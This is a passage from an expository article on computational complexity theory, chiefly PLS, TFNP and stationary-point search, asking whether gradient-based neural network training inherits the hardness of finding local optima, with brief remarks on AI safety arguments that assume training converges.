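# Does gradient-based AI training inherit the hardness of finding local optima?

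## Gradient training as a search for a local optimum

Local search is an optimisation method that starts from some solution, moves to a better one among slightly altered versions of it, and repeats until no small alteration helps. The final solution is a local optimum. Engineers use local search to shorten delivery routes. The training of neural networks, the programs behind current artificial intelligence, rests on the same idea and uses calculus to choose the alteration at each step.

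Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the effort of solving them grows with their size. Its class for local search, PLS (polynomial local search), was introduced in 1988, and most researchers believe that the hardest problems in this class have no efficient algorithm. Training looks like a search for a local optimum. If it is one, it may inherit that hardness, which would undermine some arguments about AI safety that assume training reaches an optimum. Whether it inherits the hardness depends on what exactly training searches for and how precise the answer has to be.

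### Weights, loss and gradient

Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, define a neural network as a directed graph without cycles. Numbers enter at the input nodes. Each edge has a weight, and each later node, or neuron, has a number called a bias. A neuron multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its edge, adds the products and the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, max{0, z}, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Biases behave like weights in training, so "weights" here means both, and x is the list of all of them, which has billions of entries in a large language model.

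Training needs a measure of error, the loss f(x). Brand and colleagues use the squared loss, which is the sum, over all training examples, of the squared distance between the wanted output and the network's output. For language models, the loss usually measures how improbable the model made the word that came next. In both cases the data stay fixed while the weights x vary, so the loss is a single number that depends on x.

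The gradient ∇f(x) is a list of slopes, one per weight, each the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. Its negative points in the direction of steepest descent, at least very close to x. Gradient descent takes a step that way and repeats:

x' = x − η∇f(x)

where η, the step size, is a small positive number. Take a network with a single weight w and output w·u, and one training example with input 2 and wanted output 6. The loss is (6 − 2w)² and its slope is 8w − 24. At w = 1 the loss is 16 and the slope −16, so a step with η = 0.05 moves w to 1.8, where the loss is 5.76. The next step gives w = 2.28 and a loss of about 2.07. The weight creeps towards 3, the right answer. In practice trainers estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, a variant with the name stochastic gradient descent, and the steps are therefore noisy.

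Reinforcement learning replaces the loss with a reward, which a grader or a program assigns to what the model does, and training tries to make the expected reward large. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, writes the objective as J(θ) = E[R], with θ for the weights and R for the total reward, and the update as θ ← θ + α∇J(θ). This is gradient descent on −J. But the expectation is over the model's own behaviour, so changing the weights also changes which situations and answers come up, and nobody can compute the average exactly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the usual workaround for language models, which is to sample some answers and add up the gradients of the log-probabilities of their tokens (word fragments), multiplied by the reward. A local reward optimum is a setting of the weights at which no small change raises the expected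 training reward.

### Kinds of optimum

A global optimum is the best point anywhere. A local optimum is a point that is at least as good as every other point in its neighbourhood. For continuous variables, the neighbourhood is some small ball around the point. The local optima of a loss are its local minima. A stationary point is one where the gradient is zero.

The function f(x) = 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x² has slope 12x(x + 1)(x − 2), which is zero at x = −1, 0 and 2. The function's values at these points are −5, 0 and −32, so x = 2 is the global minimum, x = −1 is only a local minimum, and x = 0 is a local maximum. Gradient descent with a small step converges to −1 if it starts just below 0 and to 2 if it starts just above. If it starts at exactly 0, it stays there. Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020) write in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* that, when there is no boundary to stop it,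 the method "can at best find a stationary point", which may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle.

A function needs at least two variables to have a saddle point. For example, f(x, y) = x² + y⁴/4 − y²/2 has minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and a saddle point at (0, 0), where the gradient is zero but f rises along x and falls along y. Gradient descent that starts at (1, 0) goes to the saddle point and stays there. If it starts at (1, 0.001) with η = 0.1, y grows by about a tenth per step at first, and after roughly seventy steps the search has left the saddle point behind and is approaching (0, 1). Noise can have the same effect as that small offset, and it can also help the search escape a local minimum. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, counts it as a benefit of stochastic gradient descent that variation between batches can dislodge the weights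 from local minima.

Computers work to finite precision, so theorists relax the definitions. An ε-stationary point is one where the length of the gradient is at most ε. It need not be near a local optimum. The falling S-shaped curve 1/(1 + eˣ) has no minimum or stationary point, but its slope is already about −0.00005 at x = 10, and the slope's magnitude falls below any positive ε further out. A second-order stationary point must also have no direction in which the function curves markedly downward, which excludes the pass in the example above. When the variables have to stay inside a region, the counterpart of a stationary point is a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point, where either the gradient is zero or the point lies on the boundary and any further improvement would lead outside the region. For f(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1, the KKT point is 0, although the slope there is 1.

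### Why NP-hardness does not fit

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n. At n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, which take a millisecond at a billion steps per second. An exponential-time algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about forty trillion years at the same speed.

For most problems of interest, nobody can prove outright that no fast algorithm exists, so theorists compare problems by reduction. A reduction from problem A to problem B efficiently translates every instance of A into an instance of B, and any solution of that instance back into a solution of the original. A fast algorithm for B therefore gives a fast algorithm for A, so if A is hard, B is hard too. The reduction does not show that A is hard whenever B is, or that every special case of B is hard.

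The best-known use of reductions concerns NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a given logical formula true. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Almost all researchers believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, which is the conjecture P ≠ NP.

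Training to a global optimum is hard in this sense. Brand and colleagues recount a 2021 proof by Goel and others that it is NP-hard for ReLU networks even with no hidden neurons, meaning no neurons between input and output. There are easy special cases. If the activations are linear and every input connects directly to every output, training under the squared loss is ordinary linear regression, which has explicit formulas for the best weights. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Why ReLU?*, restrict the weights to numbers with a limited count of digits, as on real hardware. For deep ReLU networks it is then NP-complete to decide whether any such weights bring the loss below a given threshold, while computing one exact gradient takes only polynomial time. So each step is cheap and the best destination is hard to find. (The cheap step depends on the activation. With exact arithmetic and activations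 such as z², even the sign of one entry of the gradient is probably intractable in the worst case, though rounding each activation to a fixed number of bits restores the cheap step.)

For a large family of problems, finding a local optimum is almost certainly not NP-hard, though it can still be hard. This is because these problems belong to TFNP, the class of search problems in which a solution always exists and a computer can check it efficiently. Allyn Jackson's article on the class in Communications of the ACM gives integer factoring as the classic example. Every whole number above 1 has a factorisation and checking one is quick, but finding one seems very hard.

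Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1988) argue in *How Easy Is Local Search?* that local search problems are unlikely to be NP-hard, and note that the argument applies to any problem whose solutions always exist and are easy to check. If such a problem were NP-hard, a fast procedure could decide satisfiability by calling a solver for the problem as a subroutine. For an unsatisfiable formula, a transcript of the procedure's computation, including the subroutine's answers, would be a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. Anyone could check the transcript quickly, because the ordinary steps are mechanical and the subroutine's answers are solutions, which are easy to check. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof, so NP would equal co-NP, which few theorists believe. The argument also requires that a solution always exists, because otherwise the subroutine could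 return "there is no solution", and there may be no quick way to check that claim.

Finding a continuous local minimum does not meet both requirements of TFNP, which are that a solution always exists and that a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. Fearnley and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Murty and Kabadi that deciding whether a given point is a local minimum is co-NP-hard, or at least as hard as certifying that a formula has no satisfying assignment. Finding a local minimum in polynomial time is also impossible in general unless P = NP. Finding a near-stationary point does meet both requirements if the function is smooth and bounded, because an ε-stationary point then always exists and can be checked by computing the length of the gradient. The theory of gradient descent in TFNP is therefore mostly about stationary and KKT points, and "local optimum" in summaries of it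 often means one of those.

Even checking whether a point is stationary or a local minimum can take a lot of computation when the loss has kinks, as it does with ReLUs. *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses* (2026) shows that, for shallow convolutional networks, this test can be W[1]-hard in the number of trainable weights. Roughly, any general test probably needs a running time whose exponent grows with the number of weights. This is a worst-case result, so faster tests may exist for losses with more regular geometry.

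### The class PLS

Johnson and colleagues defined the class PLS to fit local search. A problem belongs to PLS if it has three polynomial-time algorithms. The first takes an instance and produces a starting solution. The second computes the cost of any solution. The third takes a solution and either returns a neighbour with a better cost or reports that none exists, which means the solution is locally optimal. In the travelling salesman problem, where the aim is to find a short round trip through a set of cities, a solution is a tour, its cost is its length, and its neighbours might be all tours that differ from it in just two legs.

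Together, these three algorithms give the standard local search, which produces a starting solution and improves it until no improvement is left. The search must halt because there are finitely many solutions and the cost falls at every step. It finishes in polynomial time if the cost can take only polynomially many values, but costs written in binary can take exponentially many values, so the search may run much longer.

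Local search can be pictured on a graph with a vertex for every string of n bits, 2ⁿ in all. A small circuit S takes any vertex v and proposes a next vertex S(v), and another circuit V gives the height of each vertex. The task is to find a v where the proposal does not lead downhill, V(S(v)) ≥ V(v). Every problem in PLS reduces to this one. With n = 300, the graph has more vertices than the observable universe has atoms, though the two circuits may fit on a page. The only ways to learn about the landscape are to evaluate the circuits one vertex at a time or to understand how they work. Gradient descent fits this picture closely. In *The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization*, Hollender and Zampetakis (2023) use the gradient step as the proposal and the function's value as the height to show that the search for an ε-stationary point lies in PLS.

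However, a local optimum can be easy to find even when local search takes many steps to reach one, as an example from the 1988 paper shows. Each true/false assignment to the n variables of a logical formula is read as a whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. The cost of a number is 0 if its assignment satisfies the formula and otherwise the number itself. The only neighbour of s is s − 1. Local search starts at 2ⁿ − 1 and counts down until it reaches a satisfying assignment or 0. (We assume that 0 does not satisfy the formula, which is easy to check.) The countdown can take exponentially many steps, and predicting where it will end is NP-hard, because it ends at 0 exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. But finding a local optimum is trivial, because 0 is always one.

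Saying that finding any local optimum is hard is different from saying that a particular method is slow, or that the point where a method ends up is hard to predict. Only the first is a statement about PLS problems as such. Linear programming shows that a local search method can be slow even when the problem itself can be solved in polynomial time. Most known variants of the simplex method, a local search over the corners of a polytope, take exponentially many steps on certain contrived inputs, while the ellipsoid method solves the same problems indirectly in polynomial time.

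The difficulty also depends on how the algorithm can access the function. With black-box access, it can only query values, and perhaps gradients, at points it chooses. Researchers can then prove lower bounds on the number of queries any method needs, without relying on unproved conjectures. With white-box access, the algorithm receives a program that computes the function and can use anything in the code. PLS is a white-box class, and claims that its problems are hard rest on conjectures of the same general kind as P ≠ NP. People who train a network have white-box access, since they have the architecture and the data, but gradient descent makes very little use of it.

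### From a hard problem to a safety argument

The inference from PLS to the safety of AI systems is a chain with five links.

1. Some discrete local search problem is hard, in the sense that no polynomial-time algorithm finds any of its local optima.
2. A smooth function can encode that problem, so that anyone who finds a nearly stationary point of the function can read off a solution to the discrete problem.
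3. A training loss can express that function, with a network and a data set of the kind that people use.
4. The training algorithm has to solve the resulting problem, to the precision at which the encoding works.
5. A safety argument needs the solution, and fails if training stops somewhere else.

For the first link, Johnson and colleagues identified candidate hard problems, the PLS-complete problems, to which every other problem in PLS reduces. They were less sure than later authors that these problems are hard. In every study they knew of, the popular local search methods had reached local optima in reasonable time, and they thought the question of whether all PLS problems have fast algorithms "suggests no natural conjectures". The second link changes the target from an optimum among discrete neighbours to a point with a small gradient, and the resulting class depends on whether the variables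 are unbounded or must stay in a bounded region. In the bounded case, it is CLS, a smaller, continuous relative of PLS.

The direction of reductions matters most at the third link. Local optima may be hard to find for smooth functions in general but easy to find for the losses that arise in training, just as linear regression is easy although it is a special case of training a network. Showing that training inherits the hardness requires building the hard instances out of actual network parts and training examples. *The Complexity of Finding Local Optima in Contrastive Learning* (Yan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does this for one family of losses, which train a model to place similar items close together and dissimilar ones far apart. Such a construction shows that hard cases exist, but not how often they occur in the data people train on.

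The fourth link concerns what a training run has to achieve. The trainer doesn't have to solve every instance, or continue until the gradient is as small as the encoding requires. Training stops when the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

Some proposals in AI safety depend on where training ends up. The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) works on guarantees of the form "given enough resources, the trained system will have this property". These guarantees describe the equilibria of a training game, which are states where neither player gains by changing only their own strategy. The team's 2025 research agenda lists as an open problem that "we need some reason to believe that converged training implies game equilibria". An equilibrium of a game between models is different from a local minimum of a single loss, and it has its own complexity theory.

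## How finding a local optimum is shown to be hard

The evidence that local optima are hard to find comes from reductions. Theorists start from one very general problem in PLS and translate it step by step into problems that arise in practice.

### LOCALOPT and ITER

The general problem is LOCALOPT, a search on a graph with 2ⁿ vertices. A circuit S maps each vertex to the next one to try, and a circuit V computes each vertex's height. A solution is any vertex v whose next vertex is no lower, meaning V(S(v)) ≥ V(v). Fearnley and colleagues define PLS as the set of TFNP problems that reduce to LOCALOPT. This gives the same class as the 1988 definition, which uses three algorithms.

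A variant called ITER replaces heights with a rule that never moves backwards. The nodes 1 to 2ⁿ lie in a row, and a circuit C maps each node to itself or to a node further right, with C(1) > 1. The goal is to find a node v with C(v) > v and C(C(v)) = C(v), which is a node that moves to one that stays put. Suppose there are eight nodes and C sends 1 to 4, 4 to 5, 5 to 8 and 3 to 6, while 2, 6, 7 and 8 stay put. The walk from node 1 goes 1, 4, 5, 8, so 5 is a solution. Node 3 is also a solution, although the walk never visits it. Every instance has a solution, because the walk from node 1 moves right at every step and must stop somewhere in a finite row. Nodes that stay put don't count as solutions, because the last node always stays put and the problem would be trivial.

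A short reduction turns ITER into LOCALOPT. Each node v that moves gets height −v and successor C(v), and each node that stays put gets height 0 and successor 1. A node that stays put is then never a local optimum, since its successor has height −1. A node that moves to another moving node goes downhill, so it isn't a local optimum either. Only a node that moves to one that stays put goes uphill, from −v to 0, so the local optima are exactly the solutions of ITER. The reduction from LOCALOPT to ITER orders the nodes by height, highest first, so that every downhill move goes to the right. ITER is therefore PLS-complete too, as Morioka proved in 2001, and its simplicity makes it a convenient starting point for further reductions.

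### Local Max-Cut

Circuits are very different from what engineers optimise. Hardness proofs for more natural problems often start from Local Max-Cut. Its input is a graph with a weight on each edge. A solution places each vertex on one of two sides, and its value is the total weight of the edges that cross between the sides. The task is to find a solution whose value can't be increased by a single flip, which moves one vertex to the other side.

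Suppose a triangle has edge weights ab = 4, bc = 2 and ac = 1, and all three vertices start on one side, so the cut is worth 0. Flipping a would raise the value to 5, flipping b to 6, and flipping c to 3. If the search flips b, then b is alone on its side and the edges ab and bc cross the cut. Moving a to b's side would then lower the value to 3, moving c there would lower it to 5, and moving b back would return it to 0. No flip would raise the value, so the search has reached a local optimum after one step. A search that flips c first can reach the same cut in three steps, with the values 3, 5 and 6.

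In the triangle, the local optimum is also the best cut, but in other graphs a local optimum can be worse than the best cut. If four vertices form a ring with edges of weight 1, and each side contains two adjacent vertices, the cut has value 2. Every vertex has one neighbour on its own side and one on the other, so no flip increases the value. Alternating the sides around the ring would give 4.

When the weights are whole numbers, each improving flip adds at least 1 to the cut, so small weights keep the search short. The hard instances therefore need weights with many digits.

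### What a reduction has to preserve

A PLS-reduction from problem A to problem B must map every local optimum of the translated instance to a local optimum of the original. It doesn't have to preserve global optima or give every local optimum of A a counterpart in B. Yan and colleagues point out that ordinary NP-reductions have to preserve only the value of the global optimum, not the local optima.

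Johnson and colleagues proved that a problem called FLIP is PLS-complete, the first such result. An instance of FLIP is a logic circuit, a solution is a setting of the input bits, and the cost is the output, read as a binary number. Two settings are neighbours if they differ in one bit. The proof was unusually complex for such a generic problem because each problem in PLS comes with three algorithms of its own, while FLIP has a fixed neighbourhood and a fixed way of searching it. The reduction therefore has to encode most of the original problem in the circuit that computes the cost.

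They then reduced FLIP to a practical problem, finding a local optimum under the Kernighan-Lin method, which divides a graph into two equal halves with little edge weight between them. The method chains many swaps, always choosing the best one available, and may stop at any point where the chain gives a net gain. In the reduction, vertices of the graph represent signals in the circuit. Heavy edges penalise any gate whose output does not match its inputs, and the weights of much lighter edges add up to the circuit's output. In a locally optimal division, every gate's output matches its inputs, so the division gives an input to the circuit that is a local optimum of FLIP.

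In a simpler neighbourhood, where each move is a single swap, checking whether a partition is locally optimal takes very little memory. Johnson and colleagues conjectured that no problem with such an easy check could be PLS-complete, but three years later Yannakakis and Schaffer (1991) proved that single-swap partitioning is PLS-complete. They proved the same for Local Max-Cut and for finding stable states of Hopfield networks.

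A Hopfield network consists of units with states +1 and −1 and symmetric connection weights wᵢⱼ. A unit switches if its state differs from the sign of the weighted sum of the other units' states. Each switch lowers the energy E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, summed over all pairs, so the network eventually reaches a stable state. If we set each connection weight to the negative of the corresponding edge weight, E equals the total edge weight minus twice the cut, and a stable state is a local optimum of Local Max-Cut. In the triangle, E falls from 7 to −5. This hardness result concerns a neural network but not its training, because the connection weights that training would vary are given here, and the search varies only the units' states.

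Later work showed that Local Max-Cut stays PLS-complete even on restricted kinds of graphs. Elsässer and Tscheuschner (2010), in *Settling the complexity of local max-cut (almost) completely*, proved this for graphs in which no vertex has more than five edges. *Complexity of Local Search for Euclidean Clustering Problems* (2023) proves it for graphs whose vertices are points in space, both when the weights are the distances between the points and when they are the squared distances.

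The same technique reaches game theory. In a congestion game, each player picks a set of resources, such as the roads of a route, and the delay on each resource depends on how many players use it. A pure Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody can lower their own cost by changing alone. Rosenthal's potential function shows that one always exists:

φ = Σₑ (dₑ(1) + dₑ(2) + … + dₑ(kₑ))

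where kₑ players use resource e and dₑ(j) is its delay with j users. When one player changes their choice, φ changes by exactly as much as that player's own cost. The equilibria are therefore the local minima of φ, and finding one is a problem in PLS.

Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004) proved in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* that finding a pure Nash equilibrium in a congestion game is PLS-complete. They reduce from a satisfiability problem in which a clause holds when its variables are not all equal. With two variables per clause, this is Local Max-Cut, so we can follow the reduction on the triangle. Each vertex becomes a player, and each edge becomes two resources, a left copy and a right copy. A resource costs each user nothing if one player uses it and the edge's weight if two do. Each player chooses either the left copies of all their edges or the right copies. If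 everyone chooses left, b's cost is 4 + 2 = 6, and switching to the right reduces it to 0. Then a and c each have a cost of 1 because they share the left copy of ac. Switching to the right would raise a's cost to 4 and c's to 2, so both stay, and the equilibrium corresponds to the same cut as before. The potential φ has fallen from 7 to 1, the weight of the one edge that does not cross the cut.

In the special case where all players travel through a network between the same two endpoints, a standard flow algorithm finds the global minimum of φ in polynomial time without simulating the players' moves.

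### Hard problems, slow searches and unpredictable endpoints

No efficient algorithm can find local optima for PLS-complete problems unless every problem in PLS can be solved in polynomial time. This applies to all algorithms, including those that don't search by moving from neighbour to neighbour.

Hardness results about local search itself can be unconditional. *A Parameterized-Complexity Framework for Finding Local Optima* (Ganian, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes the tight PLS-reduction, introduced by Schäffer and Yannakakis, which makes such results possible. A reduction translates one problem into another, and some solutions of the new problem are counterparts of solutions of the original. The reduction is tight if, whenever a run of improving steps leads from one counterpart to the next one it meets, the two original solutions are the same or a single improving step leads from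 the first to the second. A search on the translated instance therefore takes at least as many steps as a search on the original. The countdown in the 1988 paper, which allows only one move at each point, takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps when the formula is unsatisfiable. Hence, even if P = NP, every problem that is complete under tight reductions has starting points from which local search takes exponentially many steps, whatever rule picks the next step.

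A problem can be easy even when local search is this slow. *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* (Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy, 2026) shows this with instances that have 2n + 1 variables in a line. Each variable takes one of five values, and only adjacent variables interact. If every variable starts at zero, only one single-variable change improves the score at each step, always by 1, and the search ends after 2ⁿ⁺³ − 7 changes. With 121 variables, a computer making a billion changes per second would need nearly three centuries. Yet dynamic programming, which works along the line and keeps the best score for each value of the current variable, finds even the global optimum in polynomial time.

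Local search for Local Max-Cut can be exponentially slow even on graphs where finding a local optimum is not known to be PLS-complete. Heimann and colleagues review the known cases, which depend on the maximum number of edges per vertex. With three, every sequence of improving moves has length at most order n², where n is the number of vertices. With four, reaching any local optimum from some starting points takes exponentially many improving moves, but whether the problem is PLS-complete is open. With five, it is PLS-complete.

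Predicting where a search ends is harder still. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most theorists believe it is much larger. A local search can imitate any such computation. Each solution consists of the contents of the memory and a clock, and its only neighbour is the next contents with the clock advanced by one. The search minimises the time left, so its endpoint contains the answer to the computation. Finding some local optimum remains trivial, since any memory contents with the clock at its final value are a local optimum. For several natural problems, finding the optimum that a fixed version of local search reaches from a given start is PSPACE-complete. Fabrikant and colleagues show the same for congestion games, where the task is to find any equilibrium that improving moves can reach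 from a given state. The simplex method can also encode arbitrary PSPACE computations, even though linear programming, the problem it solves, has polynomial-time algorithms.

Ganian and colleagues add a case between these. They ask for a local optimum and a chain of improving steps that leads to it from the given start, but the algorithm may choose any improving step at each point. Even when some local optimum is only k steps away, finding such a chain probably requires a running time whose exponent grows with k. Each improving step in their instances is easy to compute, so the difficulty lies in choosing the right ones.

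The unconditional results are less of a concern for training because they apply only to particular starting points and a particular way of moving, so a trainer may escape them by restarting or switching to another method. Only the conditional result applies to every method, and it assumes that PLS lies outside P.

### Evidence from cryptography

Nobody knows how to derive the hardness of PLS from the conjecture P ≠ NP, so the case for it rests on other evidence. Researchers have looked for an efficient general method for finding local optima since 1988, and nobody has found one. Such a method would also solve linear programming, which belongs to PLS, so Johnson and colleagues observed that designing it would take at least as much ingenuity as the ellipsoid method did. Cryptography provides a different kind of evidence, because it supplies problems that people deliberately built to be hard.

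To see what each cryptographic result covers, it helps to order the classes by size:

UEOPL ⊆ CLS = PPAD ∩ PLS ⊆ PLS

In UEOPL (unique end of potential line), the task is to find the end of a single, very long line of vertices. Circuits compute each vertex's successor, its predecessor and a potential that rises along the line. If a class in this chain contains a hard problem, so does every class to its right.

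Hubáček and Yogev showed in 2017 that CLS is hard if indistinguishability obfuscation exists, so PLS, which contains CLS, is hard under the same assumption. Such an obfuscator rewrites a program without changing what it computes, so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs of equal length it started from. Each hard instance encodes a long computation as a line of vertices, one for each state. A verifier confirms that a given vertex is the i-th, and the cryptography ensures that there is no shortcut to the last one.

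Obfuscation is a strong assumption, and later work replaced it with more standard ones. By 2022, Bitansky and others had a proof that assumes that learning with errors, the problem of solving noisy linear equations, is hard and that a long series of squarings modulo a large number has no shortcut. Under these assumptions, UEOPL is hard, and so is every other class in the chain.

Another line of work uses a random oracle, a random function that everyone can access, but only through queries. This restriction makes it possible to prove lower bounds without relying on a conjecture. Bitansky and Gerichter proved in 2020 that PLS is hard on average in this model, but their result does not imply that CLS, a smaller class, is also hard. *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, November 2026) proves that PPAD is hard on average too, meaning that a solver making only polynomially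 many queries succeeds with negligible probability. A hard PLS instance and a hard PPAD instance can then be combined into one problem that accepts a solution to either. The combined problem belongs to both classes and remains hard, so CLS is also hard on average in this model. By contrast, the paper shows that polynomially many queries are enough to solve UEOPL problems if the solver has unlimited computing time between queries.

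These theorems are limited evidence about real programs. In practice a concrete function must replace the oracle, and a solver can read that function's code. Fleming and colleagues note that hardness in the black-box setting does not generally carry over to this setting. Also, no one knows how to derive the hardness of PLS, or of any other standard subclass of TFNP, from the existence of one-way functions alone, which is the most basic assumption in cryptography. "On average" refers to a distribution of instances that the theorists designed to be hard, so we can't infer anything from it about typical training data.

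Another paper from November 2026, *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026), concerns a single problem inside CLS. A function on a grid of points is monotone if raising the inputs never lowers any output, and Tarski's theorem guarantees that such a function has a fixed point, where f(x) = x. One can find a fixed point by starting at the lowest corner and applying f repeatedly, which only moves upwards, but this may take a very long time. The paper reduces UEOPL to this problem. Under its strongest assumptions, an instance of M bits takes at least about M^(log M) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The reduction takes more than polynomial time, so it does not make the problem UEOPL-hard in the usual sense. The paper extends the evidence of hardness to a natural problem that has no known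 completeness proof, but it adds no new support for the hardness of PLS as a whole, because the same assumptions already made UEOPL hard.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The autumn of 2026 also showed that a widely trusted conjecture about hardness can fail. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas whose clauses contain at most three variables each, and it states that for some constant δ > 0, 3SAT with n variables cannot be solved in fewer than 2^(δn) steps. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes it, and Anthropic has published one too. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

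2^O(n log log n / √log n)

and the algorithms even count the satisfying assignments.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one form of the OpenAI algorithm with a small example. Five of the eight possible assignments satisfy both "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃". Because the clauses share x₂, their satisfying assignments cannot be counted separately. Dias and Lima then replace x₂ in the second clause with (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃, where T is an adjustable number, and the total count becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause depends only on x₃, so the formula splits into two independent pieces and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. This value and the slope −2 determine the line, which gives the original count of 5 at T = 0. The full algorithm does the same with a polynomial of higher degree and a formula that splits into many pieces.

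The gain over trying all 2ⁿ assignments is extremely small. The factor log log n / √log n, with natural logarithms, is still about 0.36 at n = 10¹⁰⁰. Dias and Lima calculate that with a hidden constant of 3, the algorithm would beat brute force only above roughly 10¹²⁶ variables. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the constants in OpenAI's proof guarantee a speed-up only if the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

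This does not give a polynomial algorithm for PLS. The new algorithm can solve LOCALOPT if we write it as a satisfiability problem with a variable for every gate of its circuits, but the running time is far from polynomial. It also depends on the number of gates N, which can be much larger than the number of bits n in a vertex. With n = 100 and N = 10,000, the exponent would be about 7,300 even if the hidden constant were 1, whereas checking every vertex takes only 2¹⁰⁰ evaluations. Batziou and colleagues likewise note that the failure of ETH for 3SAT doesn't even refute the corresponding exponential hypothesis for UEOPL.

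The hardness of PLS never rested on ETH. Deriving it from ETH in the usual way would require a reduction from 3SAT to a problem in PLS, which would imply NP = co-NP. The refutation therefore doesn't weaken the case that PLS is hard, but it is a reason to be more cautious about conjectures supported mainly by the lack of a better algorithm, since ETH had stood for 27 years. Batziou and colleagues responded by basing their result on a weaker hypothesis for UEOPL, which only rules out exponents of n^(1−ε) for a constant ε > 0. The corresponding hypothesis for satisfiability is consistent with the new algorithms, and Brunner and colleagues show that it still implies many of the lower bounds that used to depend on ETH, with slightly smaller exponents.

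### A fast algorithm inside the class

Another result from October 2026 concerns the problem of solving simple stochastic games, which lies in both PPAD and PLS. In these games, a token moves through a graph. At some vertices the first player chooses the next edge, at others the opponent does, and at the rest a coin toss decides. The first player wins if the token reaches a target. The value of a vertex is the first player's chance of winning from there under best play, and it equals the maximum, the minimum or the average of the values at the next vertices, depending on who or what chooses the edge. The list of all the values is therefore a fixed point of the function f that applies these rules at every vertex at once.

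If the game also has a small chance γ of stopping at each move, f is a contraction, meaning that if two lists differ by at most δ in every entry, applying f to both gives lists that differ by at most (1 − γ)δ. Applying f repeatedly then converges to the fixed point, but the number of steps grows with 1/γ, which can be exponential in the size of the game.

Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, avoid this long walk. Their algorithm keeps a cube that contains the fixed point. In each round, for each coordinate, it moves one of the two opposite faces inwards by an eighth of the side length. At least one face is always safe to move, because the fixed point cannot be close to both. After 104 rounds, the side is less than a millionth of its original length. Working out which face is safe is the difficult part. The algorithm splits the coordinates into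 two halves and solves a smaller contraction problem for each half, but the resulting answers are right only when the fixed point lies extremely close to a face. A majority vote over many such answers makes them reliable enough.

For d coordinates and precision ε, the running time is

(log 1/(γε))^(C log² d)

for some constant C. This is quasipolynomial: the exponent grows, but only as a power of log d. The best earlier deterministic bound for these games had an exponent of about the square root of the number of vertices, according to Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026), in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists is still open.

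Local Max-Cut is complete for PLS, so a quasipolynomial algorithm for it would have given one for every problem in PLS. The algorithm for simple stochastic games did not have this effect, because nobody had shown that these games are complete for PLS or CLS. Membership in a class only sets an upper limit on a problem's difficulty. Every search problem solvable in polynomial time belongs to PLS, even sorting a list, because, as Johnson and colleagues observed, one can declare the algorithm's output to be the only solution and give it no neighbours.

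The difficulty of finding the fixed point of a contraction depends on whether an instance can include its own definition of distance. The problem is CLS-complete when it can include one, possibly complicated, as Fearnley and colleagues recount, but it takes quasipolynomial time when distance is fixed as the largest difference in any coordinate.

The same caution applies to gradient descent. Hollender and Zampetakis proved that finding an ε-stationary point is in PLS, but membership in PLS is not by itself evidence that the search is hard. Evidence of hardness requires a reduction from a problem believed to be hard to the problem of finding an ε-stationary point.

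## The complexity of gradient descent on smooth functions

To show that stationary points are hard to find, a reduction from ITER has to turn an instance's circuit into a smooth function where any point with a small gradient reveals a solution. The function needs at least two dimensions, because the search is easy in one. If a one-dimensional function slopes down at one end of an interval and up at the other, it has a flat point in between, and the slope at the midpoint shows which half to keep. In two dimensions, a descending path can wind around every point that a search examines.

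### Building ITER into a landscape

Fearnley and colleagues encode ITER in a square region called PLS-Labyrinth. In the eight-node instance from the previous section, 1 moves to 4, 4 to 5, 5 to 8 and 3 to 6, while the other nodes stay put. The solutions are 3 and 5.

Seen from above, the region has one column and one row for each node, with the columns numbered from right to left. Each node u that moves gets a channel, which runs up column u from the bottom edge to row u, and the function's value falls all the way along it. If u is not a solution, a second channel runs left from the end of the first, still falling, until it joins column C(u). If u is a solution, the channel stops at row u and a descending path can go no further. So the channel for node 1 leads left along row 1 to column 4, the one for node 4 leads along row 4 to column 5, and those for 3 and 5 are dead ends. Deciding whether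 a channel continues requires only u, C(u) and C(C(u)), so one can write down the landscape without solving the instance.

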